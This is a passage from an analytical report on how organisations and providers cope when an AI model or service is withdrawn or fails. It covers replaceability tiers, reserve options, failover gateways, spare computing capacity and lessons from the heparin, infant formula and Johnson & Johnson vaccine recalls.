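If every suitable model is unavailable, people have to do the work themselves. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked ten heavy users in South Korea to go without language models for four working days and keep a diary. They postponed or dropped some tasks and accepted lower standards on others. Several underestimated how long work would take without AI, which is a good reason to time a drill instead of asking staff for an estimate. Participants found it awkward to ask colleagues for help, although some who did got better answers than from a chatbot.

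A few of the volunteers had lost the manual skill or never had it. One junior developer admitted to being unable to catch a bug. A student said she would have refused to take part if a coding assignment had been due that week, which suggests that the study may have missed the people who would have struggled most. The sample of ten volunteers, most of them students, also cannot represent the workforce.

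### GPT-4o and the better model that users rejected

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5, which it described as its most advanced model, the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of users protested within hours, and the company brought GPT-4o back as an option a few days later.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the protest on X. About 13% mentioned dependence on GPT-4o for work, and 27% expressed an emotional attachment to it. One creative professional called the sudden loss a huge blow to business. Another user wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." A third user had a team account without access to GPT-4o, so getting the old model back also depended on the type of subscription.

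The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using the protest's hashtag. They help explain why some people rejected the replacement, but they don't show what share of ChatGPT's users felt that way. A provider could measure that share by making the new model the default, leaving the old one available, and counting how many people still use the old one a month later.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from regular use in ChatGPT in February 2026, 641 days after its release, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). It was the default model for most of that time. Developers could not fully recreate the ChatGPT version because the last fixed version OpenAI offered them, from November 2024, differed from the later one that ChatGPT users knew.

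Users' attachment to a model makes a stop harder on them, but it may also be part of the danger. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, cites a researcher's warning that a model built to be emotionally responsive can lead users to fight its retirement. If such a model were harming vulnerable people, those most at risk might be the least willing to stop using it. Their refusal to switch would be a real drawback of the stop, but poor evidence that the model was good for them.

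OpenAI's decision to withdraw GPT-4o was an ordinary product change. Lai found that posts complaining of a forced change were more likely to talk about users' rights. People might accept losing a model more readily if the provider explained that it was dangerous, but the GPT-4o protests don't show whether this is true.

### Shelby's matrix

A measure of replaceability is more useful when an organisation considers it alongside the importance of the work. Shelby proposes a criticality-substitutability matrix for this. Criticality is how badly an important service would suffer if the AI component failed. Substitutability has three classes. A component is *substitutable* if the organisation can switch to another model or supplier with acceptable effort and delay. It is *degradable* if the service can fall back on something more limited, such as manual work or fixed rules, without more disruption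 than the organisation has decided it can tolerate. It is *irreducible* if neither is possible.

| Tier | Criticality | If the AI is lost | What Shelby recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Nothing can take over | Plan for continuity and exit, inform the board, build an alternative |
| 2 | High | Another model or a reduced service takes over | Set limits for reduced service and rehearse the change |
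| 3 | Low | Nothing can take over | Monitor, and watch for the tool spreading into critical work |
| 4 | Low | Another model takes over | Ordinary monitoring |

Organisations can easily put a component in the wrong tier by counting a fallback that exists only on paper, which Shelby calls "fictional". In one example, a bank replaces the fixed rules that flagged suspicious payments with a machine-learning model and then scraps the old system. Unless the bank has kept another way to flag these payments, the model belongs in Tier 1, even if the continuity plan lists a fallback.

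The matrix sorts a long list of uses quickly but coarsely. Shelby acknowledges that the categories are qualitative and suggests a future score based on the time and effort of switching. Stating how long the stop might last would also help, because staff may be able to cover for a tool over a weekend but be exhausted after a month. A use that is degradable in a short stop could therefore be irreducible in a long one.

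### Emails, code and emergency patients

Drafting emails usually belongs in Tier 4 because dozens of models can do it, and so can the sender. One participant in Oh and colleagues' study normally had ChatGPT correct her English messages to her professor, but during the study she decided they didn't have to be perfect. A company that uses AI to answer thousands of urgent complaints a day would have to assess that use separately.

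A coding agent, which reads, edits and runs code over many steps, is harder to assign to a tier. Other models can do the same kind of work, but the team has to connect the new agent to its systems, decide what it may change and adapt its instructions. The team could fairly test a replacement by giving it 50 tasks from its own records that have already been completed, then checking the code with its existing tests. An agent that adds minor features may be in Tier 4. An agent that repairs a payment system is probably in Tier 2, provided that the programmers can still do the repairs themselves. If an agent wrote most of the code and nobody on the team understands that code, the agent may be in Tier 1.

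A hospital triage tool suggests which patients staff should see first. Its criticality is high because a patient who waits too long may die. Another general-purpose model could produce a plausible ranking within a minute, but the hospital should not rely on it before testing it on its own patients and settling the contract and data rules. Those steps could take weeks or months. Until then, the realistic fallback is for nurses to sort patients using a written protocol.

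The tool belongs in Tier 2 only if the hospital has enough nurses who still practise the protocol. The hospital could check this by occasionally running a shift without the tool while a senior doctor reviews the nurses' decisions. It would record how long patients wait and how often nurses rank an urgent case too low. If the results are unsafe, the tool belongs in Tier 1.

### How financial regulators use the idea

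Financial regulators already ask banks and insurers similar questions about their suppliers. Under the UK rules that Shelby describes, a firm must identify its important services, set the maximum disruption each can tolerate and show that it can stay within that limit in a severe but plausible scenario. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets comparable requirements for testing, incident reporting and managing the risks of relying on outside technology suppliers. It covers AI systems that support financial services.

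A bank can judge whether it could replace its AI supplier, but it cannot see how many other banks plan to switch to the same alternative. DORA therefore also provides for oversight of critical technology suppliers. In the UK, a 2023 law lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the two main financial regulators published the detailed rules in November 2024. Shelby reports that commentators expect large AI and cloud companies to be among those designated.

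The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, has also warned about dependence on a few AI suppliers. According to Singapore Management University, the board has cited the ChatGPT outage research as an example of how to measure AI's effect on share-price volatility. Regulators could also use outages to measure whether banks could replace a model, though that is quite different from measuring volatility.

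These rules are the most developed example of regulators using substitutability, but they have two gaps when applied to stopping an AI service after an incident. They cover only finance, so they would not require a hospital to test its triage fallback. They also grew out of concern about outages, but a replacement model can respond promptly and still be wrong. Shelby therefore wants firms to set a minimum standard of correctness as well as a maximum length of disruption.

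### Why averages mislead

The figures below are invented, for a provider with 10,000 business customers. For each group of customers, the cost of a stop is the number of customers multiplied by the hours they need to find a replacement and by what each loses per hour.

| Use | Customers | Hours to switch | Loss per customer per hour | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting emails | 9,900 | 1 | $10 | $99,000 |
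| Coding agents | 95 | 72 | $200 | $1,368,000 |
| Hospital triage | 5 | 1,440 | $1,000 | $7,200,000 |

The five hospitals need 60 days to switch, and they account for 83% of the total loss. A provider that looked only at the average switching time of about 2.4 hours, or at the 99% of customers who need one hour, would wrongly conclude that the service is easy to replace. Putting a price on harm to patients is crude, but any measure that counts a delayed diagnosis as worse than a delayed email would also assign the hospitals a disproportionate share of the loss.

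Real figures show the same unevenness, though it is less extreme. In Italy, developers lost 6.4% of their productivity on average, and less experienced developers lost more. Bertomeu and colleagues found that the block hurt the share prices of smaller and newer companies more. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (2025), which also used ChatGPT outages, found that hedge funds using AI earned 3–5% a year more than those that didn't, while other kinds of fund had no significant gain.

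Traffic shares like those from the Fable 5 withdrawal have the same weakness, because a hospital may send only a few thousand requests a day, too few to notice beside those of one busy coding company. A provider should therefore report the share of users who can switch within an hour, a day and a month, and keep a separate list of the critical users who cannot.

The provider will probably need help compiling that list, because many of those users reach its model through other companies' products. It could require deployers to declare critical uses when they sign up and update the declaration each year. It would then know whom to warn first and whom to consider exempting if the danger allows it.

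## What can be held in reserve

A hospital that would take two months to replace its triage tool needs a fallback for that period, and must arrange it before losing the tool. The fallback could be an older version of the model, an open-weight model on local machines, spare computing power, a stock of earlier outputs, or people who can still do the work.

The table compares these reserves for an organisation that has prepared well. The starting times are rough estimates.

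| Reserve | What it covers | Time to start | Main cost | How it decays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older version, still running | Most of what the newer model does | Seconds to hours | Accelerators to run it | The provider retires it, often within 18 months |
| Older version, weights only | The same, once restarted | Probably days or longer | Very little until needed | Software and safeguards move on |
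| Open-weight model on local machines | Routine work, for a limited number of users | Minutes | Hardware and upkeep | It falls behind newer models |
| Reserved computing power | Nothing until another model runs on it | Under an hour | Machines that earn little | Other work fills it |
| Stored outputs | Questions and tasks that recur | Immediate | Checking them | Facts change |
| Staff | The most important cases | Minutes to hours | Salaries and practice | Skills fade and people leave |

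### Older versions of the model

An older version that still has customers is usually the easiest reserve to use. Claude Opus 4.8 filled this role when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. The provider already runs the older version and can expand it onto the accelerators freed by the withdrawn model.

Providers retire old versions to make room for new ones rather than keeping them for emergencies. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. In early December 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* listed 16 active models, and the company had retired eight others since January.

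| Provider | Notice before retirement | How long models run |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Claude Opus 4.1: 12 months; Claude Sonnet 4.5: 14 months |
| OpenAI | At least six months for most models, three for specialised variants | GPT-5: 16 months; GPT-4.1: 21 months |
| Microsoft | Date set at launch, with a reminder at least 60 days before | 18 months as standard |
| Google Cloud | Date announced once the next stable version is out | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 12 months; Gemini 2.0 Flash: 16 months |

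These policies have exceptions that matter in an emergency. OpenAI can give less notice when safety or compliance requires it, and may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. It also gave developers only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, without explaining how that fits its six-month minimum. Microsoft can retire a model early over a security or compliance problem, and otherwise refuses to extend retirement dates.

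Some customers lose access to an old version well before it is retired. Under Microsoft's policy as of May 2026, new customers can't start using a model once it is 12 months old, and a customer counts as new unless its subscription has already run that exact version. A company trying to switch from a faulty new model to an older one could therefore be blocked, even while other customers still use the older one. Running each version once before it is 12 months old would keep it available to the company for another six months. Google Cloud blocks new access only in the last month before retirement.

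All four companies steer customers towards newer models. A customer that wants to hold an older model in reserve has to be able to switch back to it, which means keeping its old instructions and test results after it upgrades. The code that connects a customer's software to a model can also stop working. In October 2026 Anthropic changed the newest version of its programming interface by removing a setting that controls how varied a model's answers are. A program that still used the setting would get an error in that version.

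A developer can retire a model without destroying it. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. In a blog post at the time, *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that no other AI lab had gone this far.

Keeping a model's weights is cheap. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which would cost about $40 a month in ordinary cloud storage at two cents per gigabyte. Using them again is harder because the provider has to find accelerators, get the old model working with current software and safeguards, and test it. A provider's promise to keep the weights also doesn't help customers if the provider itself has to shut down.

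Claude Opus 3 is a partial exception. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its app and to developers who ask. Anthropic kept it available mainly because people valued the model's character, and made no such promise for other models. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. A hospital could ask for continued access in its contract, though neither company presents this as an emergency service.

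### Open-weight models on local machines

An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware can keep using it if its usual AI provider shuts down or its internet connection fails. A model with 70 billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up about 35 gigabytes, which fits on a single high-end accelerator with some room to spare. A clinic could use such a machine to summarise letters and draft replies. The answers would probably be worse on difficult cases, and the machine would slow down if the whole staff used it at once.

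An organisation that has already installed and tested a reserve model can start using it within minutes. If it has to buy accelerators after the incident, it may wait weeks, because many others will be trying to buy them too. The model file doesn't deteriorate, but somebody has to install security updates, keep the connections to other software working and replace the model when better ones come out.

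An organisation that runs a local copy of a model also has to watch for misuse, find faults and remove faulty versions itself, because no provider does this for it. If the original service was stopped because it helped people write malicious software, many unmonitored local copies could make the problem worse.

### Reserved computing power

Computing power is useful to hold in reserve because it isn't tied to one model. Microsoft sells customers a guaranteed amount of capacity that they can move between models on the same type of reservation. It describes a migration that takes 20 to 30 minutes without interrupting service, which presumably assumes the old model keeps running during the move. If the old model were stopped suddenly, customers would lose service for that half hour, which most could tolerate.

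Idle accelerators are expensive. At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour for each accelerator, a server with eight of them costs about $175,000 a year. The owner can recover some of this by using the server for work that can be interrupted, such as processing old documents. But this work may gradually acquire deadlines, and then nobody will be willing to stop it.

A reserve for critical users could be small. A hospital that sends 5,000 requests a day averages one about every 17 seconds, and a single server could probably handle that even at busy times. Replacing a service that handles 100 million requests a day would take 20,000 times as much capacity. Reserving machines for users who can't switch therefore makes sense, while people drafting emails can wait or go elsewhere.

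No government seems to keep a public reserve of this kind. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union all fund computing for AI, but mainly for researchers and young companies. They could redirect some of this computing in an emergency. In March 2020 the US government, technology companies and universities pooled supercomputer time for research on COVID-19. Scientists used it to run calculations, which is easier than taking over a live hospital service. A public reserve would also need a tested model, permission to use it, and connections to the hospitals, all in place before the incident.

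### Stored outputs

A company can save good answers to common questions and show them to customers without running a model. Similarly, Google DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute publish more than 200 million protein structures predicted by the AI model AlphaFold, so most researchers could still look up a structure if the model became unavailable.

Software that a model has written is also a stored output. A company that asks a model every morning to chart its sales figures could instead ask once for a program that makes the chart. The program will keep working without the model, and people can inspect it. This is probably the cheapest way to reduce dependence on an AI service, but it only works for tasks with fairly fixed rules.

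Stored answers are available immediately and cost little to serve. The main expense is checking them, and rechecking them when prices, laws or medical guidelines change. They can also contain the fault that caused the stop. A small stock probably won't include a very rare dangerous answer, but if it does, the company will give that answer to everyone who asks the question. Answers generated after the fault appeared therefore need another check before use.

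### People who can still do the work

Shelby argues that human staff are a fallback only if there are enough of them and they still practise the work without AI. Training a nurse or a claims handler takes much longer than loading a model, so an organisation can't rebuild this reserve during an incident.

There is some evidence that skills can fade quickly. Budzyń and colleagues, writing in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before they started using AI and in 22.4% a few months afterwards. The patients weren't randomly assigned, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the drop.

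Staff can rarely take over all the work at once, but they can do much more when other reserves handle part of it. Suppose an assistant answers 8,000 of a company's 10,000 daily questions, and 100 employees answer the other 2,000, or 20 each. Without the assistant, the employees could answer only one question in five. If stored answers settle 4,000 questions a day and another 3,000 can wait, each employee has 30 to answer. That is feasible for a few days, but after a week 21,000 postponed questions would be waiting.

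### A reserve with the same flaw

An older version is particularly likely to have the same flaw as the withdrawn model, because a company's successive models usually share much of their training data and many training methods. Whether it has the flaw depends on where the flaw came from.

Going back one version should remove a fault that the last update introduced. But if the fault, such as a widely copied medical error, came from documents the company has trained on for years, every version may have learned it. A fault in a shared safety filter or in the software that runs the models could also affect all of them. Models with different names aren't necessarily different enough to replace each other. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for instance, had the same weights, so neither could have served as a reserve if the other's weights were flawed.

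Another company's model is more likely to differ, but it may still share the fault. Companies train on many of the same web pages, and some train on answers from a competitor's model. Suppose each of two reserves has a 30% chance of sharing the fault. If the chances are independent, both will fail in 9% of cases. If both would inherit the fault from the same source, both will fail in 30% of cases, and the second reserve adds no protection.

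After an incident, providers can check much more easily than before whether a reserve model has the same fault as the withdrawn one. Random testing would take millions of conversations to find a one-in-a-million fault. But once investigators have collected 100 conversations in which the withdrawn model gave dangerous advice, they can run the same conversations through the reserve model. If it gives no dangerous answers, they can be about 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 3% of similar conversations. This test doesn't rule out other faults, but it is quick, and providers could run it before moving users to the reserve model.

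### Heparin: waiting for the other supplier

Medicine regulators have long had to decide whether to remove a suspect product when patients would need a replacement. If a supplier with market share *s* stops, the others must raise their output by *s*/(1 − *s*) to cover the loss. A supplier with 5% of the market is easy to replace because the others need to produce only about 5% more, but if it has 50%, they must double their output.

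In early January 2008 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, learned of severe allergic reactions in dialysis patients who had received heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots during heart surgery and kidney dialysis. The drug came from Baxter, which supplied about half of the US market. Baxter recalled nine batches on 17 January, but the reports continued.

By 11 February there had been about 350 reports since late December, roughly 40% of them serious. At a press conference that day, the FDA (2008) announced that Baxter had stopped making its multiple-dose vials but said hospitals could keep using those already distributed. A recall would have caused an immediate and severe shortage. The agency advised doctors to use Baxter's heparin only when it was necessary and they had no alternative, to give the lowest dose as slowly as they could, and to have resuscitation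 equipment ready.

Baxter had about half of the heparin market, and APP Pharmaceuticals had most of the rest. While Baxter's recall was postponed, the FDA asked APP how much heparin it could make. Drug Store News' *APP announces it can cover heparin shortage* (2008) reported on 21 February that the FDA had approved more production lines and that APP was ready to meet demand for multiple-dose vials. Baxter recalled almost all its remaining heparin on 28 February, about three weeks after the FDA first worked with the company to postpone the recall.

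The date of Baxter's heparin recall depended largely on the capacity of the second supplier, APP. In *Recall of Heparin Sodium Injection and Heparin Lock Flush Solution (Baxter)*, the FDA linked the recall to having verified that APP could supply the market, and acknowledged that the cause of the reactions was still unknown. Baxter (2008) said that it and the FDA had judged an earlier recall riskier for patients than the reactions. *Food and Drug Administration* (2010), a review by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors, gives the same account, although it dates the recall to 29 February.

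Capacity may not explain the whole delay. The recall came a week after the report that APP was ready, perhaps because the FDA was checking the company's figures, or because the recall also covered single-dose vials and another product. Reports of reactions were also still accumulating, which strengthened the case for acting.

The reserve could easily have had the same flaw. Both companies got most of their raw heparin from China, and APP's main supplier was later linked to contamination in other countries. The FDA had seen no rise in reactions to APP's product by 11 February, and a later investigation concluded that the heparin APP sold in the United States was clean. FDA's *Questions and Answers on Heparin Sodium Injection (Baxter)* (2008) explains that routine tests missed the contaminant because it behaved so much like heparin. On 6 March, a week after the recall, the agency published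 a test that could detect it. The FDA says APP's ingredient passed this screening before APP became the main supplier, so scientists may have used an early version of the test.

Tests on stored samples later found the contaminant in raw heparin from as early as May 2006, about 20 months before the FDA learned of the reactions. If an AI fault stayed hidden that long, Microsoft, under its standard policy, would already have retired every version that predated the fault, and the old weights might be the only copy without it.

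Nobody knows exactly how much harm the three-week wait caused. Kaiser, Ben Abdallah and colleagues (2014), in *Contaminated Heparin and Outcomes after Cardiac Surgery*, considered it likely that millions of US patients received contaminated heparin in 2007 and 2008. PBS (2008) reported 81 deaths linked to heparin between November 2007 and February 2008. But GAO found that the FDA couldn't determine whether contamination caused any particular death, because the reports were incomplete and many patients were already seriously ill.

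### Infant formula: looking for a reserve after the recall

In February 2022 Abbott, the largest US maker of infant formula, recalled powdered products from its factory in Sturgis, Michigan. Inspectors had found serious sanitation problems and *Cronobacter*, a bacterium that can kill infants. According to FDA testimony, four babies who had consumed formula from the factory were hospitalized with infections. *Cronobacter* may have contributed to two deaths.

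The FDA looked for replacements for Abbott's infant formula only after recommending a recall. *Challenges in Supply, Market Competition, and Regulation of Infant Formula* (National Academies, 2024) reports that the agency recommended the recall on 15 February. Abbott stopped production that day and announced the recall on 17 February. The FDA had warned other parts of government about supply, but did not contact the other manufacturers about possible disruption until 18 February. It had not previously tracked national formula stocks, and asked for the data on the day of the recall. It also asked shops to limit each customer to five cans.

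Production at other US factories rose significantly by late April or early May, but about 21% of formula was still out of stock in mid-May, according to an FDA estimate reported by Supply Chain Dive. The government then made it easier to import formula, used emergency powers to give manufacturers priority for ingredients, and flew in supplies from abroad. Most of these measures began in the week of 16 May, three months after the recall.

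Supply Chain Dive put Abbott's market share above 40%, while Just Food's *FTC urges regulators to boost competition in US infant formula market* put it at 27% in 2022. Based on these estimates, competitors would have needed to raise output by between 37% and 67% to replace all of Abbott's formula. In practice they needed a smaller increase because Abbott had other factories.

The national figures don't show how much some states depended on one company. States buy formula for low-income families through a federal programme, and each gives one company an exclusive contract. FERN, a news service that covers food and farming, reported that contract holders have an average of 84% of their state's market, including sales outside the programme. If such a company lost all its supply, its competitors in that state would have to sell more than six times as much as before to replace it. Staff at the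 FTC, the US competition regulator, concluded that concentrating production can also concentrate risk.

A storm made the shortage worse. Abbott restarted the factory on 4 June, according to Just Food, but the storm flooded it and closed it again (National Academies). Abbott resumed production on 1 July, beginning with a specialty formula (Abbott, 2022). A reserve just large enough for the expected length of a stop will run out if the restart takes longer.

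Babies with rare metabolic diseases had the fewest alternatives, because the Sturgis factory was a critical producer of their special formula. Abbott agreed to leave these products out of the recall and hold them back, so the last reserve was formula from the suspect factory. It took more than two months, an independent review and extra testing before the FDA agreed, in late April, that families in urgent need could have it.

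The FDA made a similar choice when it let doctors continue using Baxter's heparin with precautions. An AI provider could do the same for a few users who have no fallback. For example, it could leave a faulty triage tool running in one hospital while a nurse checks every recommendation.

### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine: acting on six cases

On 13 April 2021 the FDA and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. Of the more than 6.8 million people who had received it, six women were reported to have developed a rare and severe type of blood clot, and one of them had died.

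The agencies could act on so few cases partly because the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines were widely available. Johnson & Johnson's accounted for less than 5% of the doses given in the United States. The agencies lifted the pause on 23 April, after finding 15 cases among nearly 8 million doses and deciding that the benefits outweighed the risk. The vaccine returned with a warning about the clots.

The pause also gave doctors time to learn how to recognise and treat the condition. Doctors normally treat blood clots with heparin, which could be dangerous in these patients. A short pause can therefore be useful even if the product returns unchanged.

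Johnson & Johnson's vaccine used a modified adenovirus, a common type of virus, to carry genetic instructions into cells, while its replacements, from Pfizer and Moderna, used mRNA. This difference mattered because the European Medicines Agency had linked AstraZeneca's vaccine, which also used an adenovirus, to similar clots the week before. If the United States had kept AstraZeneca's vaccine as its reserve, it would have had plenty of doses, but they would have had much the same problem.

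Good substitutes were probably a large part of the reason the FDA acted on six cases in 2021 after it had waited with 350 in 2008, but the products also differed. A healthy person can usually wait ten days for a vaccine, while a patient on the operating table can't wait for heparin. The 2021 pause was also harder on homeless people and others whom clinics might not reach twice, because Johnson & Johnson's vaccine needed only one dose and an ordinary refrigerator.

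### Where the comparison with AI fails

An AI provider may be able to bring in a reserve much faster than a drug company can. APP needed new production lines, and the FDA approved an additional factory only in October 2008, whereas an AI provider can copy a model's weights in minutes. But if a whole provider shuts down, its idle machines may be as little use to competitors as Baxter's idle factories were to APP.

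Two AI models are rarely as interchangeable as heparin from two manufacturers, which doctors can treat as the same drug at the same dose. A regulator that counted only the available computing power would therefore overestimate how many users could switch.

Chemists could also identify a single contaminant in the heparin and test every batch for it. An AI fault may have no such marker, and a model that passes a test can still give a dangerous answer to a question nobody tried. Attackers who lose access to a useful AI model will also look for a replacement, whereas nobody was seeking out contaminated heparin.

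## Moving users to other suppliers

Few organisations keep enough reserve capacity to run their whole workload, so most customers of a suspended AI provider will need another company's service. Each customer can prepare the software and contracts for the move in advance. But if they all move on the same day, the other suppliers may not have enough accelerators to serve them.

### How a request reaches the second model

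Suppose an airline uses an AI model to handle refund requests. In the simplest setup, the airline's program sends each request straight to one provider and stops working when that provider fails. To avoid this, the airline can put a gateway between its program and the models, either a commercial one such as OpenRouter or one it runs itself. The gateway receives every request and routes it to one of several models.

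The gateway has a list of models in order of preference. If the first model returns an error, or doesn't answer within perhaps ten seconds, the gateway sends the request to the second. After several failures in a row it stops trying the first model for a few minutes, because otherwise every customer would wait ten seconds before the gateway tried the second. It then sends an occasional trial request and goes back to the first model once those succeed. Engineers call this process failover.

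Only errors and delays trigger failover. If a model answers promptly but gives dangerous advice, the gateway will keep using it until a person takes it off the list. That person should also turn off the trial requests, or the gateway may go back to the model as soon as one succeeds, before anyone has decided the model is safe.

Switching is easier if both models accept requests in the same format. Many providers accept the format that OpenAI introduced, so a customer may only have to change an address, an access key and the name of the model. Some gateways also translate between formats. But even with a shared format, the second model may have a lower limit on document length, ignore a setting or interpret the same instructions differently.

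These differences can cost money when a model uses tools, which are functions in other software that it can call, for example to look up a booking or pay a refund. The second model might write a date in a format that the payment system rejects. It might also take over halfway through a task and repeat a refund that the first model has already paid. The airline therefore needs a record of completed steps that doesn't depend on either model, and a payment system that rejects duplicate refunds.

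The drill that measures switching time can also test a failover plan. *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) sets a useful standard for passing: employees should be able to finish the same task without asking for new access, rewriting their instructions or waiting for engineers. The airline could run the drill on one day's refunds every few months and have staff check the second model's decisions.

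The contract with the second supplier has to cover volume as well as data protection. Providers commonly give new customers a low limit on requests per minute and raise it as their spending grows. An airline that sends its main supplier 1,000 requests a minute would get little help from a backup account limited to 50. The airline can negotiate a higher limit in advance, and it can also send the second supplier a tenth of its work every day, which takes some effort but keeps the connection tested.

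A high usage limit doesn't guarantee that machines will be free, because a supplier can promise the same spare capacity to many customers. This works when customers lose their main suppliers at different times, but not when they all lose the same one at once. A customer that wants guaranteed capacity has to pay to reserve it for its own use.

When a supplier taking on displaced users runs short of capacity, it has to decide whom to serve. Without a rule, capacity will go to whoever asks first or retries most often, and a coding company's software will probably retry faster than a hospital's. A sensible rule would put medical and emergency services first, then users waiting for a response, and then work that can wait until night. The suspended provider may know which of its customers are critical, but the new supplier will need to be told.

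Giving critical users priority may not be enough. OpenAI sells a faster service called Priority Processing. OpenAI reported that during an incident in June 2026, these requests slowed down along with ordinary ones because a faulty configuration had used up capacity in shared infrastructure. Critical users would be safer with their own machines and supporting systems.

### How many displaced users the others can take

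The figures in this example are invented. At the busiest hour, all AI services together handle 100 units of demand, and each unit needs one unit of computing power. A provider that handles 40 units has to stop. Its rivals handle the other 60 and have 15% headroom, meaning they can immediately take on 15% more load with their existing computing power. They can therefore absorb 9 of the 40 displaced units, or 22.5%. To absorb all 40, they would need about 67% headroom.

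Rivals could help more people by giving them a smaller model. If it uses a third of the computing power, the same headroom will serve 27 units of demand. Serving the remaining 13 would take another 4.3 units of computing power, which rivals could free by postponing about 7% of their existing customers' work.

| What the rivals do | Displaced demand served | Share of the 40 units |
|---|---|---|
| Use their 15% headroom for a full-sized model | 9 | 22.5% |
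| Use the same headroom for the smaller model | 27 | 67.5% |
| Use the smaller model and postpone 7% of existing work | 40 | 100% |

Some users can't accept the smaller model. If they account for 2 of the 40 displaced units, rivals can serve them first on the full-sized model and use the other 7 units of headroom to serve 21 units on the smaller one. The total served falls from 27 units to 23, but the users with the most to lose keep their service.

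The rivals in this example have enough machines for 69 units. When total demand falls to 69% of its peak, perhaps at night or on a weekend, they can serve everybody on full-sized models. A provider that can safely delay a stop by a few hours might therefore leave far fewer people without service. The delay would prolong any harm the service is doing, so waiting makes sense only when the danger is slow or uncertain.

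The calculation treats the rivals as a single pool, which is too optimistic. If most displaced users choose the best-known rival, it may run out of capacity while smaller companies still have some. Gateways can spread the load if they account for how busy each supplier is, but people who open another chatbot themselves will probably choose one they know.

### Why withdrawing one model is easier

If the provider withdraws only the model that handled those 40 units, it can soon serve all of them itself with an older model on the same accelerators, assuming the older model needs no more computing power. Its rivals then need to serve only the customers who leave or can't wait for the switch.

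If the whole provider has to stop, rivals can take on 9 units on full-sized models with their own machines, but would have to lease hardware for the other 31. The obvious source is the suspended provider's idle data centres.

AI companies do lease hardware from competitors. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, whose AI business makes the Grok chatbot. The Insider's *Anthropic договорилась о сделке со SpaceX Илона Маска* reports that the site had more than 220,000 Nvidia accelerators. Anthropic announced at the same time that it was doubling the five-hour usage limits for its coding tool on paid plans.

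SpaceX had good reason to rent out Colossus 1. It had struggled to connect the site to its other data centres because of communication delays and mismatched chips, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). A suspended provider that hopes to return in three weeks has much less reason to help competitors serve its customers.

The lease terms would also be too slow for an emergency. Willison quoted a passage from SpaceX's stock-market filing that gave the price as $1.25 billion a month and said capacity would build up over May and June. Either company could end the agreements with 90 days' notice. If a government suspended a tenant with such a contract, a stop as short as Fable 5's would end long before a landlord relying on the notice period could re-let the machines. An emergency lease would need a clause that let another company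 use the machines during a suspension and returned them to the tenant afterwards.

### Spare hardware in late 2026

Rivals could also rent accelerators from another supplier if any were available, but they were scarce for most of 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cited figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that rents for Nvidia's H200 accelerator had risen 160% since January. Rents for the older H100 had risen 35%, although accelerators normally lose value with age.

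The market for computing capacity seems to have loosened in November. On 30 November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply in recent weeks. A few days later, its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* drew on conversations with brokers of computing capacity. Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter, that Anthropic was handing chips back and that SpaceX had cut its rent for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reported that a month earlier, Anthropic's stock-market filing had disclosed commitments of up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX's capacity.

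Not everyone in the industry sees a surplus. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations* reported in late November that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought supply still lagged behind demand in the short term. Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, also said demand exceeded supply, though AMD benefits if customers believe that.

Rivals could probably rent machines for a long suspension more easily in December than in October. This matters less on the first day, when only machines that already run a suitable model can help. A company that rents an unsold server has to install and test a model on it before sending it customers.

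### Three chatbots down on one morning

A second supplier doesn't help if it fails at the same time as the first. On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages. The times below are Pacific Time.

| Service | Errors began | Service recovered | What the company blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 am | 9:16 am | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 6:30 am | About 10:05 am | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
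| ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex | 7:43 am | First fix at 8:17 am; fully resolved at 9:15 or 9:55 am, depending on the report | A routing error |

Ticong compared the companies' incident records and found that all three services had problems at the same time for 93 minutes. ChatGPT may have worked normally for part of that time. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the routing error at about 8:17 and later recorded another period of errors. People also complained about Google's Gemini, but CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found no matching incident in Google Cloud's records.

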